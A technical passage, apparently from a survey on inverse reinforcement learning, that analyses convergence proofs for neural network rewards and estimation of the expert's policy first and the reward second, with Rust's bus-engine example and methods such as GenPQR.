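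With α proportional to 1/√K, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over K rounds, is of order 1/√K. Reaching an average of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The theorem assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with θ, and that the effect of the starting state fades at a geometric rate under any policy. It also assumes that the learner can compute the exact soft Q-function of each policy. The bound doesn't include the work of evaluating each policy, which may be most of the computation in a large environment.

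### Why a zero gradient is not enough

For linear rewards, Zeng and colleagues prove that maximising ℓ is the dual of the maximum causal entropy problem. This makes ℓ concave, so any stationary point (where the gradient is zero) is a global maximum. Their theorem uses the expert's exact averages, so it does not conflict with the earlier example, where the likelihood of a single demonstration was not concave.

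A nonlinear reward can have stationary points that are far from optimal. Suppose the recharging robot from the section on demonstrations recharges 75% of the time, and the learner's reward for recharging is max(0, θ). The best weight is θ = log 3, or about 1.10. If the search starts at θ = −1, the reward is zero and the learner recharges half the time. Small changes to θ don't change the reward, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. Smooth rewards can have the same problem. For example, a reward of θ² has a zero gradient at θ = 0.

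Other work on nonlinear rewards has the same limit. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which updates the reward while the expert is still acting, aims for stationarity because its loss may not be convex. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) proves a 1/√K rate for the squared gradient in general, but shows that the learned policy's total reward approaches the expert's only when the reward is linear.

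### A very wide network

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, set out to prove global optimality for a neural network reward without assuming exact Q-functions. Their reward is a two-layer network with m units,

r(x; θ) = (1/m) Σ bⱼ max(0, θⱼ · x),

where x is a vector of length 1 that describes a state-action pair. The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is "on" when its input is positive. The signs bⱼ are random and stay fixed. Each unit's weights θⱼ start at random, with a length of about 1. A second network of the same form, with weights W, represents the Q-function, and W may move at most a distance B from its starting point.

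Each round of the single-loop algorithm has four steps.

1. It samples one transition under the current policy.
2. It makes one Q-learning update, which changes W to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation on that transition.
3. It makes the new policy proportional to exp(Q), using an average of all the values of W so far.
4. It updates the reward once, in the same way as the 2022 algorithm.

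The step size is K^(−3/4) for the Q-function and of order K^(−σ) for the reward. The policy is meant to adapt faster than the reward changes. The stated rate is the same for any σ from 1/8 to 7/8, but the reward's step size is smaller than the Q-function's only when σ is above 3/4.

According to the theorem, the average squared gradient after K rounds is of order K^(−1/8), plus an error of order m^(−1/4) for network width m and fixed B. In the limit of infinite width, reducing the average to ε takes on the order of ε^(−8) rounds, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 2⁸ = 256. Leaving out constants, the bound is 100 million rounds for ε = 0.1 and 25.6 billion for ε = 0.05. Reducing the width error to ε as well takes about 10,000 units in the first case and 160,000 in the second.

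The paper also analyses a nested version that makes k + 2 Q-learning updates in round k. The table compares the bounds, again without constants.

| Algorithm | Reward updates | Q-learning updates | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | ε^(−2) | None, since the exact Q-function is given | 4 times as many reward updates |
| Zhang and colleagues, nested | ε^(−4) | ε^(−8) | 16 times as many reward updates, 256 times as many Q-learning updates |
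| Zhang and colleagues, single loop | ε^(−8) | ε^(−8) | 256 times as many of both |

By these bounds, the single loop needs as many Q-learning updates as the nested version and far more reward updates, each of which requires a new trajectory from the learner.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers continuous states and finitely many actions. It has three main conditions:

- Under every policy, the environment forgets its starting state at a geometric rate.
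- The inputs x are spread out, so that few of them lie close to the boundary where any given unit switches on or off.
- For any two settings of W, the state values log Σ exp Q differ by at most 1/(γ + ν) times as much as the Q-values do, for some ν > 0. Both differences are root-mean-square averages over the states and actions that the policy visits.

The third condition ensures that Q-learning has a single target, but it is very restrictive. Suppose there are two actions, and two Q-functions both rank the first far above the second and differ only on the first, by 1. Their state values then differ by about 1. If the policy takes the first action with probability p, the root-mean-square difference in Q is √p, so at γ = 0.9 the condition requires p to exceed 0.81. A flexible network can also represent the same pair with the actions swapped, so the second action would need a probability above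 0.81 too, which is impossible. The condition can therefore hold only if the network cannot represent such pairs, but the argument that the approximation error vanishes requires a network that can represent any Q-function.

### Linear in the weights, not in the state

The claim of global optimality relies on the reward being almost linear in the weights when the network is very wide. If training hardly moves the weights, almost every unit stays on for the same inputs as at the start. The reward is then approximately θ · Ψ(x), where Ψ(x) contains, for each unit, a copy of x multiplied by the unit's sign and scale if the unit was on for x at the start, and zeros otherwise. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls this "lazy training", in which a model behaves like its linear approximation around its starting point.

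This is a linear reward with a known feature map. If x has 20 entries and the network has 10,000 units, there are 200,000 features, all fixed by the random initialization. The reward can still be a nonlinear function of the state, because different inputs activate different units.

The convexity argument for linear rewards then applies, up to approximation error. At a stationary point, changing the reward weights cannot improve the fit against the current policy, and that policy is the best response to the reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward globally maximises the likelihood. Their proof still relies on linearity, but the features come from a random network instead of a designer.

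### The effect of dividing by m

In the usual analysis of lazy training, the network's output is divided by √m. With m = 10,000 units and a total movement of 10, a typical unit moves by 0.1, but together these movements can change the output by 10. Zhang and colleagues divide by m instead in their main text, so the same movement changes the reward by at most 0.1. For the reward to change by 1, a typical unit has to move by about its own starting length. Many units may then switch on or off, and the linear approximation is no longer justified.

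Dividing by m also makes the convergence bound easy to meet. By the paper's estimates, the squared gradient never exceeds 4/(m(1 − γ)²). With m = 10,000 units and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.04, so the untrained network already meets the target of 0.1. As m grows, the limit shrinks faster than the theorem's error term of order m^(−1/4), so any reward satisfies the bound if the network is wide enough.

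Parts of the appendix divide by √m, which would avoid this problem, but some of the error bounds in the proof would then no longer shrink as the network gets wider. The proof looks repairable, because only a small share of units can switch in a wide network whose weights stay close to their starting point.

The proof of the ε^(−8) rate has a separate gap. To show that one Q-learning update per round is enough, it wrongly bounds the fall in the squared distance between W and its target by the squared length of the step. For example, a step of length 1 that takes W from distance 2 to distance 1 lowers the squared distance by 3. The resulting bound on how closely the policy follows the reward does not depend on the reward's step size, which is implausible. A correct proof would have to account for how far the target moves when the reward changes, and it might give a different rate.

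The paper's bound on the number of demonstrations also has problems. It requires 2 log(2/δ)/(ε²m²(1 − γ)²) trajectories, which is less than a thousandth of one trajectory for m = 10,000 units, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a reward that the learner chose using the same demonstrations, without accounting for the number of rewards it could have chosen. Even a correct bound would concern only the likelihood, and a shaped version of the true reward can have the same likelihood as the true reward.

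In an earlier paper on imitation, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) also use two-layer ReLU networks and keep the weights in a ball around their starting point. They divide each network's output by √m, where m is its width. They prove that after T rounds the learned policy falls short of the expert's by an amount of order 1/√T plus approximation errors, under the reward in the class that makes this gap largest. Each round includes fitting a Q-network. The theorem guarantees a good policy but does not show that the method recovers the reward.

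### Networks that learn their own features

One reason to use a neural network is that it can discover useful features during training. For example, the reward for a robot that picks up cups may depend on the distance between its gripper and the cup, which is only a small part of the information in a camera image. A network that learns features can learn to respond mainly to that distance. In lazy training, the features are drawn at random before the network sees any data, and training only changes their weights.

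This difference can affect how well a network learns. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) describes earlier results in which the first layer of a two-layer network finds a small set of relevant directions early in training. This gives stronger guarantees than those for any model with random features. A lazy-training theorem therefore does not explain the success of a reward network that learns its features, and its bounds may poorly predict how wide such a network must be.

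Mean-field analysis lets the weights move much further. It treats the units as a distribution and tracks how it changes during training. Zhang, Huang and Yu (2022), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, prove fast convergence to a global optimum for noisy gradient descent in continuous time. *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (2019) compares lazy and mean-field training for estimating the value of a policy. Neither result covers IRL, where the reward and the policy change together.

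### The robot experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each method received a single expert trajectory. The table gives the learned policies' average true reward over three training runs.

| Robot | Cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | IQ-Learn | Single-loop method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 21 | 2,758 | 2,994 | 3,546 | 3,263 | 3,593 |
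| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,255 | 4,650 | 5,043 | 5,075 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,023 | 4,483 | 5,134 | 5,182 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,108 | 4,854 | 4,363 | 4,920 | 5,926 |

GAIL is a widely used form of adversarial imitation learning. The method f-IRL fits a reward that depends only on the state, and IQ-Learn fits a Q-function from which it derives the reward. The single-loop method reached between 83% and nearly 100% of the expert's score and had the best result on three of the four robots. Its lead over the next best method on those three was at most about 1.4%. Some of IQ-Learn's scores come from its original paper instead of new runs.

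The results show that maximum-likelihood IRL can imitate well from very little data, but they do not test the theorem. The reward networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, whereas the theory assumes infinite width. The robots' actions are continuous, but the theorem requires a finite number of actions. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained the policy for ten episodes before each reward update. A direct test would vary the network width and the number of updates, and measure the gradient or the error in the reward.

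The 2022 paper includes a better test of the learned reward. Zeng and colleagues learned a state-only reward from one version of the Ant robot and used it to train a second version with different dynamics. The new policy scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL's reward, −1 for IQ-Learn's and 320 for the true reward. The learned reward therefore transferred in part, but training on it achieved only 59% of the true reward's score.

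### Better rates and weaker conditions

Later papers improve the rates or relax some assumptions, but none of those below proves that a reward network that learns its own features reaches a global optimum.

The largest improvement in rate comes from a related problem, in which a learner fits a reward to people's comparisons of trajectories while its policy adapts to that reward. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, prove that ε^(−2) samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to reach an expected squared gradient of order ε. Halving ε takes about four times as many samples. Unlike the 2022 bound, their count includes the data for training the Q-network.

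Unlike in maximum-likelihood IRL, the policy's response affects the gradient in this problem. The algorithm estimates the effect by comparing two nearby policies and dividing by the distance between them. Dividing by a small number would normally magnify the sampling noise, so the algorithm evaluates both policies on the same trajectories, which cancels most of the noise.

The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, and it would need adapting to apply to the likelihood of an expert's recorded actions. Its policy network can have many layers, but training adjusts a fixed number of coordinates within a ball around the starting point. The Q-network applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of fixed features and must be able to represent the required values exactly. These conditions replace an assumption in earlier work that the policy's gradient is small only near the optimum. Gaur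 and colleagues give a counterexample where that assumption fails even though the policy is smooth and the values can be represented exactly.

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that guarantees no reward update lowers the likelihood, even for a nonlinear reward. If the learner judges a new reward while holding the old policy fixed, it overestimates the improvement, because the policy would adapt to the new reward. The method bounds this error and chooses the reward with the largest guaranteed improvement. The guarantee assumes that the policy is computed exactly, and it does not rule out getting stuck. In the recharging example, a search that never leaves θ = −1 satisfies it.

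*BiCQL-ML* (2025), a method for recorded data, instead assumes conditions under which each full cycle of updates brings any two reward guesses closer together, and proves that the updates then converge to a unique fixed point. Those conditions exclude a reward like max(0, θ) in the recharging example, because searches that start at θ = −1 and θ = −2 both stay where they are.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the alternation altogether. For a soft-optimal expert with continuous actions, the gradients of the log-policy and the Q-function with respect to the action point in the same direction, apart from known terms. The method learns these gradients from demonstrations with a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. It then fits the Q-function, the state values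 and the reward in turn. In most of the paper's robot and maze experiments, it trained two to three times faster than the fastest alternative and recovered rewards of similar or better quality.

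## Estimating the expert's policy first and the reward second

A search over neural network rewards can get stuck, partly because each change to the reward also changes the policy that the learner compares with the expert's. The learner can avoid this search by first estimating the expert's policy, which is an ordinary prediction problem, and then computing a reward from it. Economists have done this with dynamic discrete choice models since the 1990s, and recent papers extend their approach to large state spaces without assuming a linear reward.

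### A bus manager's choices

Rust's bus-engine problem is the standard example. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. In the model, as set out in lecture notes by the economist Iskhakov, each bus comes into the shop once a month, and Zurcher either keeps its engine or replaces it. If the engine has run x miles, the reward for keeping it is −c(x), where c is the operating cost. The reward for replacing it is −RC − c(0), where RC is the replacement cost, and the mileage starts again from zero.

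Zurcher might keep the engine of one bus and replace that of another with the same mileage, perhaps because the second engine sounded rough. In the model, such differences come from the private random shocks mentioned in the first section, which Zurcher sees and the researcher does not.

### Why random shocks and entropy give the same model

The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel variable with location ν is below x with probability exp(−e^(−(x − ν))). The probability that several independent ones are all below x is the product of such terms. If action a has location νₐ, that product is

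exp(−e^(−x) Σ exp(νₐ)).

The largest of them therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, with location log Σ exp(νₐ). If the shocks have mean zero, the expected value of the best action is log Σ exp Q(s, a), which is the value V(s) of a soft-optimal agent. Kang shows that the probability that action a is best is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the soft-optimal policy. The two agents' values therefore satisfy the same Bellman equation, and the agents choose each action with the same probability.

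The entropy bonus also has a counterpart, the average shock of the chosen action. An agent takes an unattractive action only when that action's shock is unusually large, and the shock of a chosen action a averages −log π(a | s). Averaged over the actions the agent chooses, this equals the entropy of the policy. With two equally good actions, for example, an agent that picks the one with the larger shock gains log 2 ≈ 0.69 per step on average, which equals the entropy bonus for choosing each half the time.

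The equivalence depends on the shocks being independent from month to month. This assumption is doubtful even for buses, because an engine that sounds rough in May will probably still sound rough in June.

### From repeated planning to two steps

Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm is maximum-likelihood IRL with an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equation at every mileage for each guess of the cost parameters. It works well with one state variable, but with five variables and 100 grid points for each, every sweep of the inner loop must update 10 billion states. Kang notes that Su and Judd (2012) removed the nesting by treating the values as extra unknowns in a constrained optimisation, but their method, like Rust's, needs the transition probabilities.

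Hotz and Miller (1993) showed in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* how to avoid much of this planning. The difference in log-probability between two actions equals the difference in their Q-values, so observed choices contain information about future values. If a manager replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of worn ones each month, keeping a new engine is worth log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 more than replacing it, and the two actions are equally good for a worn engine.

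These differences do not determine the Q-values themselves. The usual normalisation assumes that one action, called the anchor, has a known reward g(s) in every state. Write a† for the anchor. The soft-optimal policy gives Q(s, a†) = V(s) + log π(a† | s), and the Bellman equation gives Q(s, a†) = g(s) + γPV(s, a†). Together they imply

V(s) = g(s) − log π(a† | s) + γPV(s, a†).

This equation is linear in V and has only one bounded solution. The solution is the value of always taking the anchor, plus a correction at each step for the better options given up, which is large where the expert rarely takes the anchor. Once V is known, the log-probabilities give every Q-value, and the Bellman equation gives every reward.

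Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994), in *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice*, replaced the exact calculation of future values with averages over simulated paths. This reduces computation, but the simulator needs an estimate of the transition probabilities. Kang points out that such estimates quickly become less accurate as the number of state variables grows, unless one assumes a specific form for the transition probabilities. Problems with many state variables may therefore need too much data, even when simulation makes the computation manageable.

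### What fixes the reward in the bus problem

Kang uses engine replacement as the anchor and treats its payoff as known. In Rust's model, however, the replacement cost is a parameter to estimate. For instance, the *Rust Bus Engine Example* in the software package econirl estimates two parameters, the replacement cost and the slope of the operating cost.

The model still normalises the reward, but in a different form. It assumes that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that an engine with zero mileage costs nothing to run. Every bus restarts from zero after a replacement, so shaping the reward with a function that varies with mileage would make the replacement cost vary too. Shaping could then only add a constant, which the zero operating cost of a new engine rules out.

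These assumptions could be wrong. If old engines fetch less as scrap, replacement costs more at high mileage, and the estimates will wrongly attribute the difference to operating costs.

### GenPQR: any reference policy instead of one anchor

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, first released in 2025 and revised since, generalises the anchor in a method called GenPQR. The user chooses a reference policy μ and specifies its average reward g(s) in each state. This normalisation is written μr = g, where μf(s) is the average of f(s, a) when μ chooses the action. If μ always takes the same action, that action is the anchor. The anchor can also vary by state; for example, it could be each patient's current treatment. If μ chooses uniformly and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero.

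The method has three steps.

1. Estimate log π(a | s) with a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state.
2. Solve Q = log π − g + γPμQ.
3. Set r = Q − μQ + g.

The Q in this calculation is the Q-function of an agent that follows μ and receives the artificial reward log π − g, not the expert's own Q-function. Finding it is therefore policy evaluation, which is easier than planning because the policy is fixed and the equation is linear.

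To see why the method works, start with the log-policy reward from the first section, log π, under which the soft-optimal value is zero in every state because the action probabilities sum to 1. Every other reward that explains the policy is a shaped version of this one,

r = log π + c − γPc,

where c is the soft-optimal value function for r. GenPQR sets c = −μQ. By the equation in step 2, −γPc = γPμQ = Q − log π + g. Substituting this gives

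r = log π − μQ + Q − log π + g = Q − μQ + g.

Averaging over μ gives μr = g, as required. No other bounded c works, because the normalisation becomes c = g − μ log π + γμPc, which has only one bounded solution when γ < 1.

### Two rewards for the same manager

In a simplified example, a bus engine is either new or worn. A new engine becomes worn after a month if the manager keeps it, and a worn one stays worn. Replacing either gives the bus a new engine at the start of the next month. The discount factor is 0.9, and the manager replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of worn ones.

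Suppose the accounts show that replacement costs 3.65, in units of the shock scale. Then μ is the policy of always replacing the engine, and g = −3.65. For replacing a new engine, step 2 gives Q = −2.30 + 3.65 + 0.9Q, so Q = 13.47. The table shows the other values. Its last column gives the reward under a different normalisation, where the reward for keeping an engine is always zero.

| State and action | Probability | log π | Q | r if replacing costs 3.65 | r if keeping pays 0 |
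|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, keep | 0.9 | −0.11 | 17.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| New, replace | 0.1 | −2.30 | 13.47 | −3.65 | −1.67 |
| Worn, keep | 0.5 | −0.69 | 16.53 | −2.20 | 0.00 |
| Worn, replace | 0.5 | −0.69 | 15.08 | −3.65 | 0.53 |

Under the first reward, worn engines are expensive to run. Under the second, they cost nothing to run, but the manager likes replacing them. Both rewards produce exactly the same choices.

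The two rewards lead to different predictions if the company switches to engines that never wear out. Under the first reward, the manager replaces a worn engine 85% of the time, because the benefit now lasts. Under the second, the manager does so only 28% of the time, because installing a durable engine leaves no worn ones to replace later.

Accounts record costs in dollars, and the researcher also has to know the scale of the shocks to convert them into the model's units. If g is zero, a wrong scale only multiplies the whole reward by a constant.

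### Learning Q from recorded transitions

In a large state space, the learner cannot solve the equation for Q exactly, so GenPQR can use fitted Q-evaluation, which needs only records of states, actions and next states. It starts with Q = 0. In each of K rounds, it uses the current Q to compute the target log π(a | s) − g(s) + γμQ(s′) for every recorded transition from (s, a) to s′, then fits a new Q to the targets by regression. The learner never plans, interacts with the environment or builds a model of the transition probabilities.

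An earlier method, *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020), uses the data less efficiently. It estimates the policy, then learns the anchor action's Q-values only from transitions where the expert took that action. It then runs another regression to estimate the expected value of the next state, and uses that estimate to compute the reward. If the expert takes the anchor action 5% of the time, 95% of the transitions are not used to learn its Q-values. GenPQR uses all the transitions in its regression and does not need the additional one.

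Their error bound covers a specific kind of two-layer network and depends on the largest error in log π over all states and actions. With an entropy bonus of weight 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies that error by 20. A classifier that is accurate on average can still have a large error in a state that rarely appears in its training data.

### The error bound, term by term

GenPQR's bound uses average errors instead. Let n be the number of recorded transitions. After enough rounds of regression, the root-mean-square error in the reward, averaged over the recorded state-action pairs, is at most of order

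√(C_μ C)/(1 − γ) · [ε_F + √(d_F/n) + √(d_U/(pn))],

up to logarithmic factors. The three terms in the brackets have different sources.

- ε_F measures how far the regression targets can lie outside the class of functions that the learner uses for Q. It does not shrink with more data.
- √(d_F/n) is the sampling error of the regressions, where d_F measures the complexity of that class. If each round uses fresh data, n/K replaces n.
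- √(d_U/(pn)) is the error of the classifier, where d_U is the complexity of the policy class and p is the smallest action probability. Rare actions make this term larger because a small error in a small probability is a large error in its logarithm.

If ε_F is zero and the classes have fixed complexity, the squared error shrinks as 1/n, as it does for min-max IRL with a linear reward. Here n is the number of single transitions, whereas in the min-max theorem it is the number of trajectories.

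The full bound also has a term for stopping after K rounds, which shrinks as γ^K. The paper's neural network experiments used eight rounds at γ = 0.9, so this term could still be 43% of the initial error. The effect on the reward may be much smaller, because any error in Q that is the same for every action in a state cancels in Q − μQ.

The theorem requires both the true and the estimated policy to take every action with probability at least p in every state. An exactly optimal expert fails this condition because it never takes inferior actions.

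It also requires coverage. C_μ is the largest ratio of μ(a | s) to π(a | s), which is 10 in the bus example because the reference policy always replaces new engines and the manager does so 10% of the time. C is C_μ multiplied by two ratios that compare the states in the records with the states an agent following μ would reach.

In the bus example, C is infinite because the theorem requires the agent to keep visiting every state that follows a recorded action. The records include worn engines, but an agent that always replaces the engine will soon have only new ones. The requirement is stronger than necessary, since the same argument works with a weaker measure that the paper uses for the regression terms. This measure requires only that the records cover the states and actions reached by following μ from a recorded transition. Its value is 28 if the records come from a long run of the manager's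 policy.

Even then, the bound is loose. Suppose the classifier estimates that the manager replaces 11% of new engines when the true rate is 10%, and the learner solves for Q exactly. The error in the reward is about 0.12, while the bound is 2.9.

### When repeated regression goes wrong

The condition that ε_F is small, called approximate Bellman completeness, can matter more than it appears to. In Kang's example, the first of two states leads to the second, which leads to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The learner represents the values as w in the first state and 2w in the second, so w = 0 gives the true values. The discount factor is 0.99, and 99% of the data come from the first state.

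Kang uses this example to show that a related method, temporal-difference learning, can diverge. Fitted regression also diverges, because the targets are equal in the two states but the learner can only represent values where the second is twice the first. Each round multiplies w by about 1.94, so a starting value of 1 grows to about 760 after ten rounds. The learner's function class must therefore come close to every target that arises during the rounds, even if it contains the right answer.

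Linear dynamics would remove this difficulty. In a linear MDP, PμQ is linear in the known features for any Q, so the learner can add log π − g directly and use regression only for the remaining part.

### Experiments with a known anchor

The GenPQR paper compares the two methods in a simulated environment adapted from the DeepPQR paper, with five state variables, five actions and an anchor whose reward is zero. Both methods start from the same policy estimate. The table shows the mean squared error in the reward, averaged over 100 runs, with ten steps per trajectory.

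| Trajectories | Transitions with the anchor | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when anchor transitions are scarce. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions, only about 800 transitions contain the anchor. DeepPQR's error then exceeds 4, while GenPQR's stays below 0.5.

Another comparison, with 1,000 trajectories, shows that a good fit to behaviour reveals little about the reward. Four methods used the same policy, estimated by adversarial IRL (AIRL), so they predicted the expert's actions equally well. AIRL learns a reward by training a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's. The reward error was 0.63 for GenPQR, 0.79 for DeepPQR, 2.17 for AIRL and 3.40 when the log-policy itself was used as the reward. GenPQR's error fell to 0.37 when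 it estimated the policy by behavioural cloning instead.

These experiments test estimation but not the normalisation, because the simulated anchor's true reward is zero and both GenPQR and DeepPQR are given that value.

### Choosing the smallest reward

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, released in December 2025 and revised since, selects, among all the rewards that explain the expert's policy, the one with the smallest mean square over the states and actions the expert visits. This method needs no anchor. In the bus example, it gives a reward of 0.16 for keeping a new engine, −1.76 for replacing it, −0.12 for keeping a worn engine and 0.16 for replacing it. However, there is no reason to think the manager's own reward is the one with the smallest mean square.

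The data are N consecutive state-action pairs from one expert trajectory. The method estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, takes its logarithm, and subtracts the part that shaping can explain. If the policy class has complexity D and contains the expert's policy, and the penalty is zero there, the squared error in the reward is of order

λ² log(1/α) · Dτ/N,

up to logarithmic factors and a further factor of log(1/α). Here λ is the weight of the entropy bonus, α is the smallest action probability that the class allows, and τ is roughly the number of steps the trajectory takes to forget its starting point.

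This bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ), unlike GenPQR's. The subtraction is an orthogonal projection, which cannot make an error larger, whereas in GenPQR, errors in log π can accumulate along the path of the reference policy. But this result assumes the learner can compute the projection exactly, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and the long-run distribution of the expert's states.

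The paper also considers the case where the learner knows only that the expert's Q-function is smooth. With d state variables and smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives), the squared error shrinks as N^(−2β/(2β + d)), up to logarithmic factors. For β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data with two state variables and 11 times as much with ten. No estimator can achieve a better rate in general, even if the learner is told which shaping function to use. The difficulty therefore comes from estimating the policy, and choosing a different normalisation in advance would not avoid it.

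For learners who do not know the transition probabilities, the paper provides an estimator that approximates them with p basis functions and uses a second, independent expert trajectory. Its error bound is much weaker. One term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9. The same term contains the sixteenth power of the maximum length of the basis function vector, which is 100 million for ten basis functions that can all equal 1 at once.

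### An assumption the data cannot check

None of these methods requires a linear reward, but each needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. GenPQR uses a normalisation, for which the user supplies one number g(s) for every state. A linear reward with few features can fit the expert badly, in which case the user knows that the features may be wrong. The user can't detect a wrong normalisation this way, because for any μ and g some reward satisfies it and reproduces the expert's policy exactly.

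The same is true of the discount factor, since the construction works for any γ below 1. It is also true of the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. If such a policy comes from habit, GenPQR still returns a well-defined reward, but that reward need not describe anything the person values.

Some alternatives to an anchor are easier to test. AIRL can recover a reward that depends only on the state, but Kang shows that this also requires that transitions be deterministic, that the states be sufficiently connected and well covered, and that training reach its exact optimum. The bus example rules out a state-only reward. Keeping an engine always leads to a worn one and replacing it always leads to a new one, so a manager who cared only about the state would replace new and worn engines equally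 often.

Support for an anchor has to come from outside the behavioural data. Geng and colleagues applied DeepPQR to 11 airlines' decisions about which of 1,770 routes to enter, assuming that staying out of a market earns nothing. The five routes with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, which is plausible because Dallas is its largest hub. But when they increased the number of competitors in the model, American became more likely to enter markets, while most other airlines became less likely to. They suspect that an unrecorded factor affects both competition and American's rewards, a problem that an anchor does not solve.

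Another option is to measure g. Suppose one dataset records states and actions, and another records states and outcomes but not actions. If people in both follow the same policy π, the average outcome in each state is the average reward under π, so the user can set μ = π and estimate g by regression. In a simulation with 20 actions, GenPQR with a zero-reward anchor had an error of 0.44. Using outcomes from 100 trajectories instead of the anchor gave about the same error, and using 5,000 reduced it to 0.21. Because the outcome data contain no actions, the user cannot directly check that the two groups follow the same policy.
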